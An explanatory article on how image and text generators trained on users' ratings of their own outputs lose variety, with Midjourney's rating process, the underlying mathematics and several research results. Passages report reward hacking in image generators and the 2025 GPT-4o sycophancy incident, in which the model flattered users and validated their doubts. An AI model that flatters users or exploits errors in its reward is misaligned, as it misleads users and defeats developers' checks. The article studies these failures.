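# Feedback loops when creative generators learn from ratings of their own outputs

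## How a generator comes to be trained on ratings of its own output

A creative generator is a machine-learning model that produces images, text or music from a written request, called a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of existing material, much of it from the internet. Imitation alone doesn't ensure good output, because the collection includes dull pictures as well as good ones and a short prompt leaves most details unspecified. Many developers therefore add a later stage, in which people rate the generator's outputs and the developer adjusts it to produce more of what the raters liked.

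Users can most easily rate the outputs already on their screens, which come from the current version of the generator. The developer trains the next version on these ratings, users rate its outputs, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the rating loop. A rating round is one collection of ratings, either on the outputs of one model or on one fixed pool of images.

Midjourney, which sells an image generator of the same name, is the main public case. Its images have a house style, a recognizable look that appears when a prompt doesn't specify a style. In The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’*, an August 2022 interview, the founder David Holz described the look as whimsical and a bit abstract, heavy on blues and oranges, with one woman's face that appeared so often that people called her "Miss Journey". Holz did not know where the face came from but supposed that it was in one of the training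 datasets, so ratings are probably not the only source of a house style, though they do seem to be a large one. Midjourney's later announcement, *Personalization (--p)*, described the defaults that fill in an open prompt as the "combined biases and preferences of our community".

### One turn of the loop

The user's choice can be as small as a click. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, illustrate it with the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom". Midjourney's generator returned four images, and the user "upscaled" one of them, meaning that they asked for it in a higher resolution. Only upscaled images went into JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures. In the standard method, a full turn runs like this:

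1. A user writes a prompt.
2. The generator produces several candidates.
3. The user picks one, by upscaling it, pressing a like button or choosing the better of two on a ranking page.
4. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices. This is a second model, which takes an output and returns a number predicting how much raters will like it.
5. The developer retrains the generator so that its outputs get higher numbers.
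6. The developer releases the new generator.
7. Users write new prompts and rate the new outputs, and these ratings feed step 4 of the next turn.

Step 3 leaves out much of what the user thinks of the images. The click records which of four images the user chose but not why, and a user who dislikes all four and rewrites the prompt may leave no pick. Users also cannot choose an image that the generator did not produce.

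### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every output a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the rater picks A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%.

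To fit a reward model, the developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73% probability of choosing the higher-scored image as rewards of 2 and 1. If raters compared March images only with each other, and June images only with each other, no recorded choice directly measures the gap between a March image and a June one. Any ranking across the two pools then relies on the reward model's extrapolation.

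The formula extends to a choice among K candidates, such as Midjourney's grid of four. Each candidate's probability is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K. With rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the user picks the best image 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20% and the worst 7%. Because the user picks a different image almost half the time, a developer needs many choices before the estimated rewards become stable.

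The model also uses a single scale of reward for everybody, although people's tastes in pictures differ. The developer therefore recovers a blend of the raters' preferences, with more weight on those who rate more. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about rating images for Midjourney, argues that a user who generates a hundred images and keeps one doesn't need a model whose typical image wins more than half of random comparisons. That user wants the best image in the batch to beat everything else, which is much harder to train for. A generator can improve on the pairwise measure while producing fewer of the rare, surprising images that such a user wants.

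### From scores to a new generator

If the developer trained for reward alone, the generator would pile up on whatever the reward model scores highest, including outputs that it overrates by mistake. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer looks for the generator that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new generator, starting generator)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new generator's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting probability. It is zero when the two generators are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Ferbach and colleagues note that this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

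If a generator answers the prompt "dog" with a glossy painting half the time and a plain photograph the other half, and paintings earn one more unit of reward, the share of paintings rises from 50% to 73% with β at 1, to 88% with β at 0.5, and to 98% with β at 0.25. The solution multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a pencil sketch with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much raters would have liked it.

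A developer can also skip the reward model and train the next generator on the images that users picked, which are called curated data. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this shifts the generator in the same direction as training with a reward model, even though nobody computes or maximizes a score. When users pick from a very large number of candidates, one round of retraining on the picks gives exactly the solution above with β equal to 1. The effect is weaker with fewer candidates. If users choose one dog picture out of four under the same rewards, paintings make up 68% of the picks, compared with 73% when the number of candidates is very large. (The proof assumes that the new generator reproduces the curated data perfectly, which no real one does.) Another company could therefore train on a public collection of upscaled Midjourney images and absorb some of the preferences of Midjourney's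 users without seeing a rating.

Ratings are on-policy when people made them on outputs of the model that the developer is now training, and off-policy when the outputs came from a different model ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as it currently behaves). A like on today's image is on-policy today but becomes off-policy once retraining has changed the generator. Whether that matters depends on how much the generator has changed.

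### What Midjourney has made public

Midjourney has used its customers' choices to improve its models almost from the beginning. Holz told The Verge in 2022 that data on what people liked making with the model had made everything look much better in the latest update, and that the company had put no human art into it. In September 2023, he mused that Midjourney could ask everyone to rate things and call the result version 5.5 (CEOInterviews, *David Holz on model development*, 2023). The company has also offered an hour of free computing time to each day's top 2,000 raters and threatened to ban anyone who used bots or mashed buttons (*New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*). In July 2024, it made its new model the default for all users because it wanted as much usage data as possible before building the next one (*Version 6.1*).

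The record is fullest for Midjourney's version 8, which reached users in 2026. Before release, the company held at least three "rating parties". *V8 Rating Party!* sent users to a page that showed two images at a time, made from random community prompts, and asked which was more beautiful by their own taste. Users could skip a pair when unsure. The company warned that the images were not representative of the coming model and were meant to be plain, boring "and even bad", because labeling junk was an important part of the process. *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* set aside one day for prompts that ask for written text in the picture, to tune typography. It still asked raters which image was more beautiful, so an attractive poster with a misspelled word could presumably beat a drab one with correct spelling. *V8 Rating Party* announced a third round, which moved from learning what is bad to learning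 what is good, again on images unlike the coming release.

These ratings were deliberately off-policy, which was sensible because a reward model fitted only to polished images has little basis for scoring a failure. But the rating parties could not show how much people would like the finished V8, because nobody there saw its images.

That changed with the public test, which began on March 17, 2026, according to Midjourney's documentation page *Version*. Midjourney told users in *V8 Alpha* that the best way to help was to like or dislike as many of their own V8 images as possible. These ratings were on-policy for the alpha model. They also differed from the party ratings because the person rating had usually written the prompt and knew what they wanted. Party guests compared rival images, while these users judged each image against their own standard, which can drift as people get used to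 better pictures. The company also urged testers to turn on personalization, which steers the generator with a user's own earlier ratings, and V8 accepted profiles from version 7. Some of the images being rated had therefore already been shaped by ratings from the previous version.

Version 8.1 followed on April 30. Midjourney's *High-res rating* asked for rankings of "raw" images at full 2K resolution, which no earlier rating party had used. Midjourney's *V8.1 Updates* reported that rating data was helping to improve quality for version 8.2 and offered a new set of images to rank. Version 8.2 launched on July 24, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), and Midjourney's *Version 8.2* thanked users for rating images "to make this possible". This documented cycle, from one release through ratings to the next release, took about twelve weeks.

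Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure under a California law on training data, lists human ratings and preferences among the company's data, along with material from users and synthetic data. It does not explain how ratings change the generator, and it omits the reward model, the training algorithm and the share of each type of data. The announcements do not specify which model made the images in the ranking pools or how long old ratings stay in use. Steps 4 and 5 of the list above therefore describe the textbook method, and Midjourney may do something else. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog, the AI researcher Jim Fan supposed that the company was using upscale choices as a reward signal on a massive scale, but he labeled this a guess, and it remains unconfirmed.

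Music services also learn from their users, though the public evidence is more limited. Suno, which runs a popular song generator, lists "user Content" and "User Activity Information" among its training sources in its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*. This shows that Suno trains on what people do on the service, but Suno defines user activity in a separate privacy notice, so the disclosure alone doesn't show whether thumbs-up ratings are included.

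### Three questions that often get merged

This cycle can cause at least three problems, though people who worry about it tend to describe a single one, a generator training on its own output. A developer can have any of the three without the others.

Coverage is how well the rated outputs represent the next model's outputs, which the reward model will have to score. Midjourney found a gap in coverage when it noticed that nobody had ranked images at 2K. Such a gap can appear in a single round, even if the raters' tastes don't change.

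A deployed model can change the people who rate it. Users learn which prompts work, come to like a look or tire of it, and sometimes leave. If the model causes a change in prompts, choices or tastes, and that change enters the next training data, it is called a performative effect. Some of these changes are deliberate, as when Midjourney told V8 testers that the model might require "totally new prompting styles". In that case, the prompts in the next round would differ from those in the last even if nobody's taste in pictures had changed.

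Selection itself can remove variety. In the dog example, the raters are fixed, the rewards are known exactly and every rating is fresh, yet plain photographs fall from half of the output to about a third after one round of picking from four outputs. A measured loss of variety like this is called narrowing. Rating new outputs can repair a gap in coverage, but here it would only record the same preference again.

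## How much one round of preference training narrows the output

One round of training against a fixed reward model reduces a generator's variety, sometimes by more than half on a given measure, before anyone has rated any new outputs. If version 8 of a generator looks more uniform than version 7, the feedback loop is therefore a good explanation only when the loss of variety is larger than one round would have produced from the same starting model. Several groups have measured the loss from one round in open image generators.

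### From raters' choices to a biased score

Raters comparing two pictures tend to choose the brighter, more detailed and more finished one, even when they are trying not to. Gwern rated 5,445 pairs of Midjourney images and reported having to make an active effort not to upvote the glossy, unoriginal picture, particularly after many ratings. Gwern also ignored the prompts because so many attractive images failed to follow them. This is one person's account, but users who rate images to earn free computing time probably make less effort to resist the glossy picture.

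Raters also never rate the collection as a whole. Someone who picks the saturated sunset in every pair may still not want every picture to look like that, and pairwise choices don't record this.

Fitting a reward model turns the tendency into a number, which then applies to every prompt, including those whose authors wanted something gloomy or ugly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing against a universal aesthetic standard, tested what happens then. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad, such as blur, dim light or a negative mood. Each generator in the test made one image from the plain caption and one from the rewritten caption. The question was whether a reward model, given the rewritten caption, would put the image that fitted it better on top. (A large vision-language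 model supplied the correct answers, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones.)

CLIP, a general model that scores how well a picture matches a text, got 91% of the pairs right. HPSv2.1 (Human Preference Score), a public CLIP-based reward model fine-tuned on human preferences, got 57%. Its successor, HPSv3, got 38%, so it usually gave the higher score to the pretty picture that the prompt hadn't asked for. The bias was weaker in PickScore, another model fitted to human choices, which got 85%.

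The same paper reports that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical polished AI images score around 10 to 15. About 10,000 other real artworks also scored well below AI images, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. A possible explanation is that these reward models learned mostly from photographs and AI images, so an 1893 painting is outside their range. Guo and colleagues accept that there is a gap but argue that a generator trained on such scores will learn to avoid the style whatever the cause. That prediction seems right, but *The Scream* is much weaker evidence of what raters like than the paired test.

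### From a biased score to a uniform output

Training would exaggerate raters' taste even if the reward model measured it perfectly. In the earlier "dog" example, raters choose the glossy painting over the plain photograph 73% of the time, but with the penalty β set to 0.25, paintings make up 98% of the output.

The training method can add a distortion of its own. Many recent image experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each image gets an "advantage":

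advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the difference between nearly tied scores. Two images with scores of 0.45 and 0.25 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two images with scores of 0.351 and 0.349. A difference that may come only from noise, or from the scorer's slight bias toward strong color, then changes the generator as much as a real difference in quality. They call this an "illusory advantage".

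Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resulting loss of variety. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The prompts describe specific images, such as a portrait of an elderly woman with arched eyebrows or a Rococo painting of a fire hydrant. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open image generator, for 300 steps on HPS-v2.1 scores with each of two published versions of GRPO.

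| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Spread of saturation, brightness and contrast | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |

Under Flow-GRPO, the reward rose by 18% while the coverage of art styles fell by three quarters and the spread of tones by more than half. DanceGRPO also reduced variety on every measure, but by less. Chen and colleagues also asked 20 evaluators which model best delivered the variety that a set of prompts requested. For tone, the evaluators chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

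These figures may understate the total effect of preference training. Guo and colleagues think that FLUX.1-dev probably had some aesthetic training before its release. If so, the loss shown in the table comes on top of an earlier one.

The amount of narrowing depends heavily on when the developer stops training. Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward. The score rose throughout training, but around step 160 the images started to become severely oversaturated. This is reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the images instead drifted toward an unnaturally dark look. The house style therefore partly reflected the reward model's errors, and a developer who switches reward models between versions could change the style even if users' taste stayed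 the same.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found similar behavior in a different generator, Janus-Pro. Training on HPS made its scenes vibrant and oversaturated, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so step 160 isn't a universal limit. They also trained it on an object detector, which only checks whether the requested things are in the picture, and that version drifted toward simple scenes with the object in the middle. Apparently a reward can narrow the output even if it doesn't measure beauty, although Hong and colleagues judged this by looking at the images and didn't measure the variety.

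A second scorer does not reliably detect the problem. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on HPSv2 cut the share of correctly rendered style requests from 83.9% to 75.2%, yet scores from three quality scorers not used in the training all rose slightly. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the score from an aesthetic scorer did fall, from 6.42 to 5.89 under Flow-GRPO. Whether a second scorer detects the problem seems to depend on which blind spots it shares with the first.

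### How much of this is avoidable

Both of these groups also proposed a remedy, and the results suggest that a single round doesn't have to cost this much.

Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats. In their main version, a separate model compares the images in pairs. As a control, they computed win rates from the same UnifiedReward scores, and most of the drift toward darker images disappeared. Part of the damage must have come from how training used the scores, since the reward model hadn't changed.

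Their explanation for the improvement is less convincing, because the near-tie problem remains. Two images that nearly tie still get win rates of 1 and 0. The improvement may come more from limiting the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, the top image's advantage can reach about 2.6 when computed from scores, but only about 1.5 when computed from win rates, so one oversaturated image with an extremely high score no longer dominates the update.

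Chen and colleagues corrected the reward. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, bringing the score closer to human judgment. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar but general correction in the reward model's internal representation of the prompt, then trains the generator on the corrected score. The HPS score still rose, to 0.343, and all four measures of variety ended slightly above those of the original FLUX. In a blind comparison of five models on 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators picked D²-Align's images as the best 48% of the time.

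This is encouraging, but D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, while the GRPO methods it was compared with trained for 300, so some of the advantage may come from stopping early. SRPO, a third method in the comparison, also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety. But its HPS score finished at 0.296, below where it started, so it doesn't show that reward can rise without a loss of variety.

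### A case from text: GPT-4o

The best-documented failure in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI found that the updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

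OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy before releasing the update. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It began a full rollback on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

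OpenAI did not measure variety, so this isn't direct evidence of narrowing. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI's check was weak because thumbs clicks were both part of the reward and among the measures in the A/B tests. A company that trains an image generator on likes and then approves the release because testers like the images would have the same difficulty.

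### Telling wanted losses from unwanted ones

Losing some of this variety is arguably an improvement. An untuned generator also produces mangled hands, muddy scenes and pictures that ignore the prompt, and many measures count these failures as variety. Preference training does bring improvements of this sort. Hong and colleagues found that training Janus-Pro on HPS raised its realism score on a standard benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45 and its prompt consistency score from 0.24 to 0.30.

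The reward models are poor at recognizing malformed images. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as sound and the other as visibly malformed. HPS gave the sound image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%. A popular aesthetic scorer did so in 42% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best of the existing models tested, in 68%. A developer who trains on such scores therefore can't assume that the outputs that disappeared were defective.

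Researchers can separate the two kinds of loss in a few ways. One is to name the desired variety in the prompt, as DivGenBench mostly does. If the prompt specifies Rococo and the generator returns its usual glossy picture, training has added an off-prompt output. Guo and colleagues found the same with a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its image from the rewritten, "ugly" caption fitted that caption no better than its image from the plain caption did.

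Another is to change only the reward. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another open generator, that had gone through the same kind of training with different goals. When the prompt asked for something unattractive, the original model's average HPSv3 score dropped by 5.2 points, as it should. The version trained to follow prompts dropped by 4.9, and the version trained on PickScore by only 2.8. Reinforcement learning as such had cost little here, and the loss came mainly with the aesthetic reward. (The PickScore version still moved in the requested direction about as often as the original. It just didn't go as far.)

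Fine-tuning methods that reach similar rewards can keep very different amounts of variety. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, measured the loss of variety separately from the loss of recognizable, on-prompt content. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to please a fixed aesthetic scorer. An existing method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, with an average visual distance between images of 0.24. Their own method reached 7.87, with a distance of 0.53, so much of SEIKO's loss of variety wasn't necessary to reach that score. SEIKO's images also fit their prompts less well, with an average ImageReward score, which reflects prompt fit, of −1.69, against 1.14 for the more varied model.

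The most direct test would be to have people remove the malformed and off-prompt images from both the old and the new model's output, then measure the variety among the rest. If the new model's remaining images are still less varied than the old model's, then its making fewer bad images can't explain the loss of variety.

None of this settles how varied a generator should be when the prompt leaves the style open. A company may reasonably decide that most customers want attractive images by default, and Guo and colleagues accept this as long as the generator still obeys an explicit request for something else. Google's Nano Banana, at least, seems to do both. It averaged 12.1 on HPSv3 with ordinary captions, well within the range of polished AI images, and 2.7 when the captions asked for something unattractive.

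## Predicting what repeated rounds of selection do

In the dog example, one round of picking from sets of four reduced plain photographs from half of the output to about a third. The next round starts from that third. Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens over repeated rounds when a developer trains each new generator only on users' picks. Anyone can use their result to predict later rounds, provided that tastes stay fixed and each generator reproduces the picks perfectly.

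### The curation formula

Suppose that the current generator produces output x with probability p(x). It makes K candidates independently, and a user picks one according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each of the K places holds x with probability p(x), and x then has to beat the candidates in the other K − 1 places. Adding up over the places, the probability that the user's pick is x comes to p(x) × H(x), where

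H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates)

and the average runs over everything that the other candidates might be. A generator that reproduces the picks perfectly gives x exactly this probability, so one round multiplies the old probability by H(x). The factor grows with the reward of x. It can't exceed K, so picking from pairs can at most double an output's share in one round. With K at 1, the user has no choice, H is 1 for every output, and nothing changes.

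When K is very large, chance differences among the candidates average out, and the factor becomes

H(x) = exp(r(x)) / (the generator's average of exp(r))

Because the denominator is the same for every output, each round multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by exp(r), and t rounds multiply it by exp(t × r). The KL-penalized optimization described earlier multiplies it by exp(r/β). The two are equal when β is 1/t, so ten rounds of retraining on picks produce the same generator as one optimization with β set to 0.1. Repeating the round has the effect of a weak penalty even if nobody chose one.

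The effects of selection compound because each round starts from the generator the previous round produced. If a developer optimized the same reward every time and always penalized divergence from the original generator, the tenth round would give the same result as the first.

### Three styles over ten rounds

Suppose a generator answers an open prompt in style A 40% of the time, style B 35% and style C 25%, and that their rewards are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Raters prefer A only weakly, choosing it over B 55% of the time and over C 60% of the time. A test with a hundred pairs could easily miss the preference for A over B.

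| Rounds | Candidates per pick | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 43.4% | 34.5% | 22.2% |
| 1 | very many | 46.8% | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | very many | 71.1% | 22.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 71.1% | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| 10 | very many | 88.5% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

After ten rounds with many candidates, style C has almost disappeared, although raters would still choose it over A in 40% of direct comparisons. Ten rounds would take a little over two years at the pace of Midjourney's one documented cycle, which took about twelve weeks.

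Selection works more slowly when each round offers fewer candidates, because a weak output often wins when its few rivals happen to be weak too. For small differences in reward, choosing from K candidates gives roughly (K − 1)/K of the maximum speed, which is half for pairs and three quarters for a grid of four. Ten rounds of picking from pairs therefore do about as much as five rounds with very many candidates.

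The ratio of B's share to A's also falls at a regular rate, by 18% per round with many candidates and by about 9% with pairs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that for any K of 2 or more, the share of a lower-reward output relative to a higher-reward one falls by at least a fixed fraction per round, and that this guaranteed fraction grows with K. If raters prefer A to B by a steady margin, a developer should see the ratio of B's share to A's fall by a similar fraction with each version. A sudden drop in one version, or a drop in a style that raters like, suggests some other cause, such as new training images.

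### Why the average rises and the variance vanishes

With many candidates, the growth in reward follows from a short calculation. Write s for exp(r), which ranks outputs in the same order as the reward itself. Since each output's share is multiplied by s divided by the average of s, the new average is

average of s² / average of s = average of s + (variance of s / average of s)

The gain in one round is the variance divided by the average. If every output had the same reward, the variance and the gain would both be zero. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest value s can take.

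The average reward can never exceed that highest value, so the gains from all rounds add up to a finite total. The gains must therefore shrink toward zero, and the variance must shrink with them. In the three-style example, the average reward rises by 0.024 in the first round, when the variance is 0.025. After ten rounds with many candidates, the variance is 0.005, and the next round raises the average by only about 0.005.

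A plateau in the scores may mean that the generator is now as good as raters can recognize. In this theory, it may also mean that the candidates have become so similar that picking among them no longer changes much.

A style's factor depends on how its reward compares with the current average, which keeps rising. A middling style can therefore gain share for a few versions, while it replaces worse styles, and then begin to lose share.

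### What happened to ten classes of pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They started with a generator trained on 50,000 of these photographs. In each round it made 50,000 images, a simulated user picked 2,500 of them, and the researchers retrained the generator on the picks.

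In the first experiment, the reward was five times an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. The preference was far stronger than any in the three-style example, since a picture with an airplane probability of 1 would beat a picture with a probability of 0 in 99% of comparisons. The experiment confirms the direction of the process but provides little evidence about its speed with real users.

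The second experiment is closer to what a rating page does. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its own best guess, so it didn't favor any class by design. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became more unequal with each round. Three independent runs gave similar curves. A question such as "which image is more beautiful?" doesn't specify a subject or style either. If a generator's portraits usually come out more polished than its street scenes, the same mechanism would favor portraits.

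Precision, which measures how many generated images look like plausible real ones, rose in both experiments, so the individual images did not get worse. A developer who judged these generators one image at a time would probably have approved every version. But FID, a standard measure of distance from the real collection, got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the lopsided class shares.

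Later groups have repeated the airplane result. Wei and colleagues ran a similar loop for 20 rounds, and airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. The simulated users' tastes also shifted slightly toward the generator's output in each round. All of these experiments used small images and software in place of human raters, so they are a much better test of the mathematics than of how people behave.

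### What the theory leaves out

Even in the ideal case, the loop can end with more than one output. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the outputs that share the highest reward, and that these keep their starting proportions relative to each other. If ink drawings and watercolors tie for the highest reward and start at 30% and 10% of the output, they end at 75% and 25%.

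The winner is also only the best of what the first generator could make. The pencil sketch from the dog example stays at zero however many rounds follow, and a very rare style may spread too slowly to matter. Suppose a fourth style in the example has a reward of 0.6, higher than A's, but starts at one output in a million. With many candidates, it would need about 65 rounds to catch up with A, or 15 years at twelve weeks per round.

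A real generator copies the picks imperfectly, which can remove styles or create new ones. A style that makes up 0.1% of the picks on average has about an 8% chance of being missing from a sample of 2,500, even if raters like it as much as everything else. A neural network may also blend two styles into a new one, which the formula rules out. The theory also assumes that users' tastes stay fixed, while Wei and colleagues let them change.

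The assumption of one shared reward matters more. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that the average of exp(r) still rises when raters differ from one another and choose inconsistently, so disagreement alone doesn't stop selection. The outcome can change when groups of raters want clearly different things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which one of two rewards, chosen at random, governs each pick. They proved that if there are many candidates and the two rewards differ enough, the styles they favor both survive, each in a share close to the share of picks its reward controls.

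In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the variety that survived depended heavily on how evenly the preferences were weighted. They measured the spread over classes by entropy, which is 0 when all images belong to one class and 2.30 when the ten classes are equally common. Entropy ended at 0.032 with one preference, 1.098 with two of equal weight, and 1.687 with five. But when one preference governed 30% of the picks and another governed 70%, it ended at 0.036, about as low as with a single preference. A generator that served those two preferences in proportion would have scored about 0.61.

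The curation formula suggests one reason why minorities do badly. Suppose two groups of users have equally strong but opposite preferences between two styles. If users pick from pairs, the minority's style loses more than half of its comparisons with the other, so its share shrinks every round until it is gone. With a grid of four, a 30% minority can preserve its style only if its members choose it over the other more than 90% of the time. A minority below 25% can't preserve its style at all, because even a style that its fans always pick can at most quadruple its share of their picks. With very many candidates, the 30% minority needs to choose its own style only 70% of the time. A larger K can therefore protect a style that some users like much more, although it speeds up the loss of styles that everyone likes a little less.

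### Retraining without anyone choosing

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the common, simpler claim that a generator trained on its own output will exaggerate whatever tendencies it already has. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers gave language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical, effusive tone. In each cycle, they had the current model write new text and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on it. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

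The traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a gain of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later. In the experiments with chat answers, the exceptions were sensitive to small changes. In one case, optimism grew when they started with 24 example texts but decayed when they used 26. The growth also never recurred when they repeated the original run ten times with different random numbers.

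This result doesn't conflict with the curation formula. Nobody selected anything in these runs, so they correspond to K = 1, where the factor is 1 and the formula predicts no change. The fading presumably comes from imperfect copying. The result does count against the idea that reusing a model's own output is enough to amplify a trait.

Roe and colleagues also tested a preference loop using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. To imitate users who consistently like the newest version, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared.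 In the one setting where it still occurred, it stopped after the second cycle.

The contrast fits the earlier point about where each round starts, and Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of cycles that build on one another. But restarting may protect less when the training data are users' picks. Those picks already reflect earlier selection, so a generator that restarts from its original weights and learns the latest picks thoroughly ends up much like one that never restarted. Restarting should help mainly when brief training or a strong enough penalty keeps the generator close to the original. Roe and colleagues did not test restarts with real users choosing among candidates, and they worked with text and small datasets.

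In their DPO runs, the measured unpredictability of the models' wording rose at first as the traits grew, and fell only in the runs where the text became badly incoherent. A house style can therefore get stronger for a while without reducing every kind of variety.

### Narrowing without ratings

Some loops narrow without any raters. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions and had it write 10,000 more. They then trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process for 50 generations. By the sixth generation, every expression in the sample was true. By the 39th, no diversity remained.

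The sampling temperature of 0.8 likely contributed, because it shifts sampling toward more probable continuations. This acts like a mild preference for whatever is already common, repeated in every generation. Starting from scratch probably mattered too, since each new model learned only from the previous model's output. Roe and colleagues restarted from a broadly trained model in their experiments, which could supply variety that the new data lacked.

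Generated images can converge even without retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to a model that describes pictures. The description of each image became the prompt for the next. They ran 700 chains of 100 steps each, using 100 deliberately varied starting prompts and seven temperature settings for the describing model. One chain began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The same subjects recurred across chains, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music".

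They sorted the endings into 12 groups. That number depends on the clustering method, which gave more groups for each temperature alone than for all temperatures combined, so the recurring subjects are better evidence than the number of groups. The 50-word limit on descriptions may also have strengthened the effect by excluding unusual details. In another test with four generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

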